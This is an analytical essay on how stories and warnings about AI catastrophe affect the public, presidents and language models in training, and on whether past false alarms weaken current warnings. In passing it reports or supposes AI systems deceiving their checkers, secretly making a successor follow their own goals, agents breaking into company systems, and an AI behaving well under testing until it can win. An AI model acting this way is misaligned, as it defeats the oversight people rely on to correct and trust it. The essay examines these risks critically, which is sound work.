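Researchers have tested the effects of news about AI more thoroughly than those of novels about it. Critics often say that warnings of extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading false information or treating some groups unfairly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI catastrophe, present harm or the benefits of AI, and a fourth group read none.

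A few minutes of reading the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. On a ten-point scale the increase was about 0.3, and it was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Concern about present harm did not consistently fall. In one experiment, the headlines seemed to lower people's rating of how serious such harm would be by 0.4 points out of 10, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in a larger experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the everyday harms than a catastrophe. These results answer the complaint for the public, but not for critics who worry about the limited time and money of politicians and research funders, since Hoes and Gilardi studied neither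 group.

People can also accept a warning and do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend emphasizing jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they looked for messages that motivate people, which may not be the ones that describe the danger best.

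### People who already expect the end

Many people in these audiences have firm beliefs about the end of the world before they encounter any story about it. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end within their own lifetime. The researchers recruited people for religious variety, so the national share may differ somewhat.

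Billet and colleagues had developed their questionnaire in six earlier studies with 2,079 people. It measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether people will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then assigned each participant at random to consider economic, environmental, geopolitical, social or technological risks, the last of which included unregulated AI. Participants rated how serious the risks were and whether they would support extreme measures against them, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

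People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more serious. Those who expected the end soon were also more willing to support extreme measures, which contradicts the idea that such people have given up on the future. Those who expected God to end the world were less willing to support such measures. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that one result puzzled the researchers. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, but they also supported more extreme action to prevent it. Billet suggested to DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and a role for themselves in bringing it about, find the threats easier to live with, which would explain their tolerance but not their support for action.

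The study bears on the claim that fear of AI is a religious apocalypse in disguise. Nonreligious participants did not expect the world to end supernaturally, did not look forward to the end and thought it was further away than religious participants did. So a secular person who fears extinction does not simply hold a believer's view with God removed. But the study offers little evidence about AI itself, because only about 280 people considered technological risks, and AI was one of several examples. The survey also cannot show that beliefs about the end cause people's reactions to a risk, since someone who is already alarmed about AI might conclude that the end is near.

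### Stories that reached presidents

A story that changes few people's minds could still matter if one of those people is a president. In three well-known cases a president did see or read the story, but its influence on policy is harder to establish.

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before it aired. He wrote in his diary, which Mental Floss quotes, that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war", and he did not question his policy.

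Craig (2023) claims more in *The Day After*, writing that the events of that fall, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's language toward Moscow did soften in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Other events may explain the change at least as well. In the same months, he was briefed on America's plans for nuclear war and learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed the Soviet leadership. He had also said on the radio in April 1982, long before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, has called it a myth that Reagan sent a telegram crediting the film with helping to bring about the treaty.

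The influence of *WarGames* is easier to trace. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed it in *Dark Territory* (2016). In June 1983 Reagan saw the film, in which a teenager accidentally breaks into a military computer by telephone. A few days later, at a meeting about other matters, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

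Specialists had been warning about the weakness of these computers since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the film's screenwriters. Through the film, their warning reached a president who had apparently not paid attention to it before. The film led Reagan to ask about hackers. The directive did not address the more famous danger in the plot, a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war by itself.

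President Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. According to press reports from 1998, it alarmed him so much that he asked officials whether the plot was plausible. He met with scientists that April, and soon afterwards asked Congress for nearly $300 million to prepare for biological attacks, including money for a stockpile of vaccines and drugs. But the government was already worried. A Japanese sect had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, Congress had begun paying to train American cities for such attacks in 1996, and defectors had described the Soviet biological weapons program. The novel may have made Clinton act sooner, but nobody can show that his request depended on it.

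After watching *WarGames*, Reagan asked experts whether its plot could happen, and Clinton did the same after reading *The Cobra Event*. If Vessey had told Reagan that the military's computers were safe, Reagan probably wouldn't have issued the directive. Fiction can have considerable influence over which dangers a leader asks about, but that is different from creating fear of a danger that doesn't exist.

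### What AI models learn from text about AI

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Much of the text about AI describes systems that lie, resist being switched off or seize power, so a model that is told it is an AI might behave the same way. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this possibility in a 2025 essay and called it "self-fulfilling misalignment". If he is right, stories about dangerous AI would make AI more dangerous as well as more feared.

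In an early test published in January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about whether Claude cheats to get a better score. The documents included no examples of cheating. Those that described Claude as a cheat made the models cheat more, and those that said the opposite made them cheat less. The kind of training Anthropic uses for its products removed the most severe behavior, but not every effect.

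Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. They trained each model, which had 6.9 billion adjustable settings, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they used ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, including those about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added new documents, about one percent of the total, in which AI systems facing a difficult choice behaved either badly or well.

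The researchers then gave the models more than 4,000 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The new documents covered some of these scenarios but not others. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the researchers had also trained the models as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

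| What the model read | Scenarios the new documents covered | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, only at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI, throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

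In the clearest result, documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent, and the improvement extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. Removing text about AI also helped, but much less.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent might partly reflect more random choices. The 74 percent for documents added at the end is too high to explain that way. But after assistant training, the model whose training had included text about badly behaved AI throughout chose the bad action less often than the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear picture of it. If so, removing every frightening story from a model's training data could be a mistake.

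The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of fiction alone. The new documents included science fiction passages, film summaries, research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and the researchers did not measure the effect of each kind. They separately tested stories about good machines, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than documents that directly described an AI making a difficult choice, possibly because most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. Nobody ran the same comparison with stories about evil machines, so it is unknown whether a story like *The Terminator* has an effect by itself.

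These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers trained each version only once because every run was expensive. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a long task, so the results do not show whether training on such text would change how an agent with real access to computers behaves.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, a commercial model, says that an early version sometimes repeated details from an invented scenario about a deceptive AI. The company traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts from its own safety research, which had ended up in the training text. The problem is awkward because the source was research rather than fiction, and researchers have to describe bad behavior to study it. Tice and colleagues think developers will get further by adding good examples than by trying to remove all the bad ones.

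## Whether past false alarms count against the warning about AI

People who dismiss the warning about AI usually point to history and seldom mention experiments on audiences or models. They argue that earlier generations also expected the end of the world and were wrong, so the present one is probably wrong too. Several well-known writers have made this argument, and most add claims about where the fear comes from and what it resembles. The strength of this argument depends on which failed predictions people count and why the predicted disasters never happened.

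### Pinker's comparison with the year 2000 fault

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress, and adapted it for a newspaper. He accepts that climate change and nuclear war are real dangers, but he compares extinction by AI to the Y2K computer bug. Although he admits that one false alarm does not make every alarm false, he thinks the Y2K scare shows that even experts fall for stories in which technology punishes human pride. He traces this plot from Pandora's box to "more than 250 end-of-the-world flicks".

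Pinker also thinks that false alarms do harm. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. People have limited money and attention, so a long list of exotic dangers may distract them from real ones. It may also make them give up. He cites a 2013 survey in which most people who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. Billet and colleagues, however, later found that Americans who expected the end soon were more willing to support drastic measures.

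He makes his case about AI itself in *We're told to fear robots*, another extract from the book, published in Popular Science. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal. Like LeCun and Zador, he traces the wish to dominate to evolution. He compares fearing it in a machine to fearing that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle. He also rejects stories in which a machine turns everything into paper clips after being told to make them. He says they assume that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand a simple request.

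These two arguments do not fit together well. If intelligence does not supply goals, a very intelligent machine could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of attacking straw men on this point and others, according to *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*.

Some of Pinker's evidence also no longer holds. He wrote that he knew of no projects to build a machine with general intelligence, although DeepMind and OpenAI were already trying to. He added that no program had made a move toward "taking over the lab". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's own research systems. This was far from taking over, but anyone reassured by the absence of such incidents in 2018 should now be at least somewhat worried. A point he borrows from the computer scientist Ramez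 Naam has held up better. A machine that designed a faster chip would still have to wait for a factory to make it, with materials from all over the world. This would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would not stop one if people were glad to build the chips.

### Andreessen's moral panic

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) rejects the warning in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He claims that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, has caused a moral panic, and he refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. He concedes that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", because he sees AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, no more alive than a toaster. He also asks what evidence could show that the warning is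 false.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published notes on the essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. His question points to the argument's main weakness, which is that a collection of false alarms cannot show what share of all alarms are false. In 1925, for example, the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that lead in gasoline would slowly poison the public. The United States took about half a century to begin removing it.

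A program does not have to be alive to do damage, as computer viruses and the agents that broke into Hugging Face have shown. Andreessen's question about evidence is a better objection. Parts of the warning can be tested, and tests have since supported the claim that AI systems will sometimes deceive the people or programs that check them. But nobody can safely test the most important step, which is whether a more capable system would take permanent control.

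Andreessen suspects that people paid to study the risks of AI exaggerate them. One could equally suspect him of understating them, since his firm, a16z, invests in AI companies.

### Harper's extinction panics

Harper's theory of extinction panics is more careful, though it could be mistaken for another dismissal. He thinks that people always have some fear of the apocalypse, but that it rises sharply when science, technology or world politics changes quickly, and fades once they get used to the change. He calls these episodes "elite panics", in which powerful people create and spread the fear because they worry about keeping their privileges. In the 1920s they included eugenicists, politicians and scientists, and now they include politicians, executives and technologists. In his account, their worry turns into panic because they are convinced that human beings are too selfish and violent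 to save themselves, and this conviction then becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

Harper writes of such people, "Our panics are often puffed up, our predictions simply wrong." Some people predicted in the 1920s, and others in the 1960s and 1980s, that machines would make human life and labor obsolete, but this did not happen. Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, took the danger seriously. *R.U.R.* troubled him so much when it opened in Tokyo in 1923 that he set out to build benevolent robots.

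But Harper also writes that the nuclear fears of the Cold War had a real basis and that today's problems are "fundamentally new". He objects to panic because it makes people passive, but he wants governments to treat AI and other existential risks as urgent priorities and fund work on them.

His theory is therefore more useful for explaining when such fears spread than for deciding whether they are justified. Members of the elite feared real dangers, such as nuclear war, and imaginary ones, such as the decline of the white race. Members of the elite also disagree about AI. Andreessen, a billionaire with a large stake in the technology, belongs to the elite as much as the company heads whose warnings he rejects.

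### What twenty failures prove

Numbers make the argument from failed warnings easier to judge. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from past trials when nothing else is known about it. The rule adds one to the number of times the event has happened, then divides by the number of trials plus two. If *n* warnings have all failed, the next one has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of coming true. After twenty failures, that is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

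The extra one and two come from Laplace's assumption that, before any trials, every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the true chance is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks faster as *n* grows when *p* is large, so each failure makes high values of *p* less likely. Averaging all the values of *p*, weighted by this probability, gives 1/(*n* + 2).

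The result never reaches zero, and 4.5 percent is not a small chance of extinction. By coincidence, it is close to Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 percent, so the twenty failed warnings are not grounds for calling Carlsmith an alarmist.

However, the rule has an odd starting point. It gives a probability of one half before any trials, so a person who had never heard a prophecy of doom would have to give the first one even odds. Suppose she starts at 1 percent instead, as if she had already seen one prophecy come true and ninety-nine fail. Twenty more failures lower her estimate only to 1/120, or about 0.8 percent, because she already expected failures.

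The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence against a warning that claimed only a modest risk. If twenty independent dangers each had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 36 percent chance that none of them did. Ehrlich said the famines were certain, so their absence proved him wrong. But a scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent already expects it not to happen, so its absence would not prove the estimate wrong.

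Counting past cases is most useful to people who know nothing about the mechanism. Laplace saw this limit in his own rule. He used it to calculate, from 5,000 years of recorded history, that the odds of the sun rising the next day were 1,826,214 to one. He then added that the odds would seem far higher to anyone who understood what causes day and night.

### Which warnings to count

The answer also depends on the reference class. The table applies Laplace's rule to several classes that people have used or might use.

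| Past cases | Number | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prophecies of the end of the world, mostly religious | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| End-of-the-world films | 250 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Earlier waves of fear that machines would replace people | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Warnings by scientists about their own field, counting only human extinction | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| The same four warnings, counting any catastrophe of the kind they feared | 4 | 1 | 33% |

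The figure for prophecies comes from a Wikipedia list that Thelot mentions in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay dismissing the present warnings. Most of the prophets were Jewish, Christian or Muslim, and many worked from the same few books of scripture, so their failures are not two hundred separate tests. The failures are good evidence that nobody can calculate the date of the end from the Book of Revelation, but AI researchers do not use that method. The critic Adam Kirsch makes a similar distinction in *Apocalypse, Constantly*, his Atlantic review of Lynskey's history. He writes that the dread of extinction has always existed and "only the mechanism changes", but that the Last Judgment is a matter of faith, whereas nuclear war and global warming are "empirical realities".

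It makes even less sense to count films as failed warnings, because every new zombie movie would then be evidence that AI is safer. Pinker doesn't count them this way. He mentions films only to show how popular the plot is.

The third row covers the three periods Harper names, the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s. The alarms in those periods were about the right subject, but the machines of the time could do very little of what people feared. These false alarms show that people tend to expect thinking machines too early, but they are not evidence of what would happen once such machines existed.

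The four warnings by scientists concern the atomic bomb, genetic engineering, the year 2000 computer fault and grey goo. Only the atomic scientists saw a catastrophe of the kind they feared, when the bomb destroyed two cities and an arms race followed. In 1974 biologists who had learned to join DNA from different species asked their colleagues to stop some experiments for fear of creating a new disease. The experiments soon resumed under safety rules, and no such epidemic followed.

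These scientists are the closest match for the AI researchers, because they knew the technology and had reasons to want it to succeed. But the list has only four of them, and someone else might choose a different four. With so few cases, the high percentages in the last two rows mostly reflect Laplace's assumption of even odds at the start, so they don't show that scientists' warnings usually come true. Someone who starts at 1 percent instead ends at about 0.3 percent after the 200 failed prophecies, and at just under 1 percent after the four scientists' warnings, none of which was followed by an extinction. For that person, the choice of class matters less than the starting point, which can't be worked out from any list of past warnings.

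The long history of false prophecy is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the danger from AI, but it doesn't justify keeping that estimate low after seeing evidence about AI itself.

### Warnings that people acted on

A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people prevented it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut back the gases. NASA scientists later simulated a world without that agreement, in which about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with.

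Some warnings fail because people prevent the disaster, so a count of failed warnings can understate the risk of doing nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that five of twenty failed warnings concerned real dangers that people averted. None of the twenty disasters happened, so Laplace's rule still gives the next one a 4.5 percent chance of happening. But the same rule gives a chance of (5 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 27 percent, that the next danger is real and would do serious harm if nobody acted. Anyone deciding whether to take precautions needs the higher figure, because the lower one already includes the effect of precautions.

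Pinker has a good answer to people who too readily claim that a warning prevented the disaster it predicted. He compares the programmers who took credit for the quiet New Year of 2000 to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. Defenders of a warning have to show that the danger existed and that somebody's action removed it. The ozone warning passes both tests. The famine warning fails, because work on better crops started long before Ehrlich's book. The year 2000 repairs pass in part. Countries that made no preparations did much better than experts had forecast, but Pinker goes too far when he writes that they had no problems, since Italian courts and towns did.

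The warning about AI is likely to lead to the same dispute. If companies tighten their controls and no catastrophe happens, skeptics will call the warning false and its supporters will credit the controls. Testing what a system does in a sealed environment with the controls switched off would help settle the dispute.

False alarms still do harm, as Pinker says, and how much depends on what people do in response. The fear of Iraqi weapons led to a war. Testing a model before its release does far less harm, so a small chance of disaster can be enough to justify testing but not the air strikes on data centers that Andreessen accuses some of his opponents of wanting.

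### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Harper observes that nearly every generation has expected to be the last, "and yet the human species has persisted". That is true, but if the species had died out, no one would be left to say so. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no one to record them. Similarly, a mountain seems safer than it is to someone who asks only the climbers who came back.

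Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, apply this to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions and exploding stars. Scientists estimate the risk from how often these events occurred in the past. But if a very large one had happened recently, nobody would have survived to study it, so every surviving species looks back on a fairly quiet history. They conclude that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

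The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this bias does not exist. Suppose there are two possible worlds, a safe one with a 1 percent risk of extinction per century and a dangerous one with a 50 percent risk. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 90 percent in the safe world and about 0.1 percent in the dangerous one. Someone who initially thought both worlds equally likely and wakes up after ten centuries should apparently favor the safe one by more than nine hundred to one. On the opposing view, she should not favor it at all, because she could not have observed anything except survival.

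The philosopher John Leslie tested this kind of reasoning with a story about a firing squad. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. If they had hit him, he would not be alive to notice, but it would still be strange for him to say that his survival needs no explanation. He should suspect that they missed on purpose. The story suggests that survival is evidence of safety.

The case is harder if there are a great many inhabited planets. Some would survive for ten centuries even at a risk of 50 percent per century, and their inhabitants would all remember a clean record. The fact that someone had survived would therefore not show whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to reason from one's own existence, and so about whether it would still be evidence of a low risk. On balance, the firing squad analogy seems the better guide, since a survivor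 wants to know how dangerous her own planet is, not whether there are lucky people somewhere.

The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. No machine able to defeat humanity has ever existed, so humanity's survival until now is not evidence about whether it could survive one, just as the years before a bridge opens are not evidence about whether it can carry traffic.

Smaller disasters provide more usable evidence because they leave witnesses. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe, and survivors wrote about it. Small asteroids hit the earth often enough for scientists to count them, and larger ones have left craters on the moon, where the evidence doesn't depend on anyone surviving. Astronomers can use both to estimate how rare the largest impacts are.

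People survive partial AI failures, too, and can report them. METR's dozens of incidents and the attack on Hugging Face begin that record. If the incidents grow more serious as AI systems become more capable, the warning will look stronger. Several years of much better systems without worse incidents would count against it.

However, extending such a record to the extreme case is risky. Pinker notes that the largest events on record are few and scattered, and often depart from the smooth curve that fits the smaller ones. An AI system that could recognize a test might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, so a record without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

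### Where the fear comes from

Andreessen traces the fear of AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. He wrongly says that the invention in *Frankenstein* rises up and seeks to destroy humanity. Mary Shelley's creature takes revenge on the man who made and abandoned him. Frankenstein himself fears for humanity, and he destroys the female companion he promised the creature because the two might have children who would threaten the human race.

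Even a correct history of the warning about AI would not show whether it was true. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by a fire and saw a snake seize its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments confirm it.

The argument from origins has a stronger version. If films would have made people afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, then widespread fear is not evidence of danger. This is a good reason to ignore opinion polls on whether AI is dangerous, and perhaps to discount an expert who offers only dread. It is not a reason to discount an argument that can be checked step by step, or a transcript of what an AI agent did.

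Yudkowsky's warning against treating films as evidence applies equally to people who use films to reassure. Writers choose events that make a good story, which are seldom the most likely ones. In the extract in Popular Science, Pinker reminds readers that when the computer HAL gets out of hand in *2001*, an astronaut disables it with a screwdriver. HAL has already killed the rest of the crew by then, and in any case the scriptwriters decided that the screwdriver would work.

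### The shape of a religion

A more scholarly source for the religious comparison is *Apocalyptic AI*, an article by the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008). Geraci identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by robotics and AI researchers, above all Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would escape death by moving their minds into machines. When he developed the article into a book in 2010, he also interviewed researchers, as well as devotees of the online game *Second Life*.

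Geraci's work is weak support for the claim that fear of AI is religious, because he was describing hope. People who expect AI to kill everybody do not expect it to give them a purified body. In a later book, extracted in ThePrint, he says that most Hollywood films about the end of the world are not apocalyptic in the strict sense, because no better world follows. Most warnings about extinction are not apocalyptic in that sense either.

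Thelot also tries to fit the fear of AI into the pattern. He lists six stages of a typical story about the end: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a misaligned machine threatens everyone, a few gifted researchers solve the problem, and an age of abundance begins. He concludes that the warnings are less interesting for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

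Thelot's stages combine the beliefs of people who disagree. Some company heads predict both great danger and great abundance, but many who warn of extinction want development to stop and do not regard a catastrophe as the way to paradise. Thelot's pattern also fits dangers that are plainly real. His own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the earth, the danger would be real even though their announcement would sound like a prophecy and people would hope for rescue by a few experts.

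Scholars can be too eager to find such patterns. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* describes how Alison McQueen heard an echo of the Book of Revelation in a 2001 speech by George W. Bush because he said that terrorists might hide in caves, though caves were a plausible hiding place. Jones's stricter test requires an open reference to religion. It would include Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon, but not Carlsmith's six steps or the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

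Andreessen calls concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult, citing Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with his own examples added in brackets. The definition begins with a belief in "a coming fundamental transformation of society", which Andreessen shares. He expects AI to give every child an infinitely patient tutor, help cure all diseases and make interstellar travel possible. These expectations are closer to the beliefs Geraci studied than a warning of extinction is. If resembling a religion were enough to refute a forecast, Andreessen's would be refuted too.
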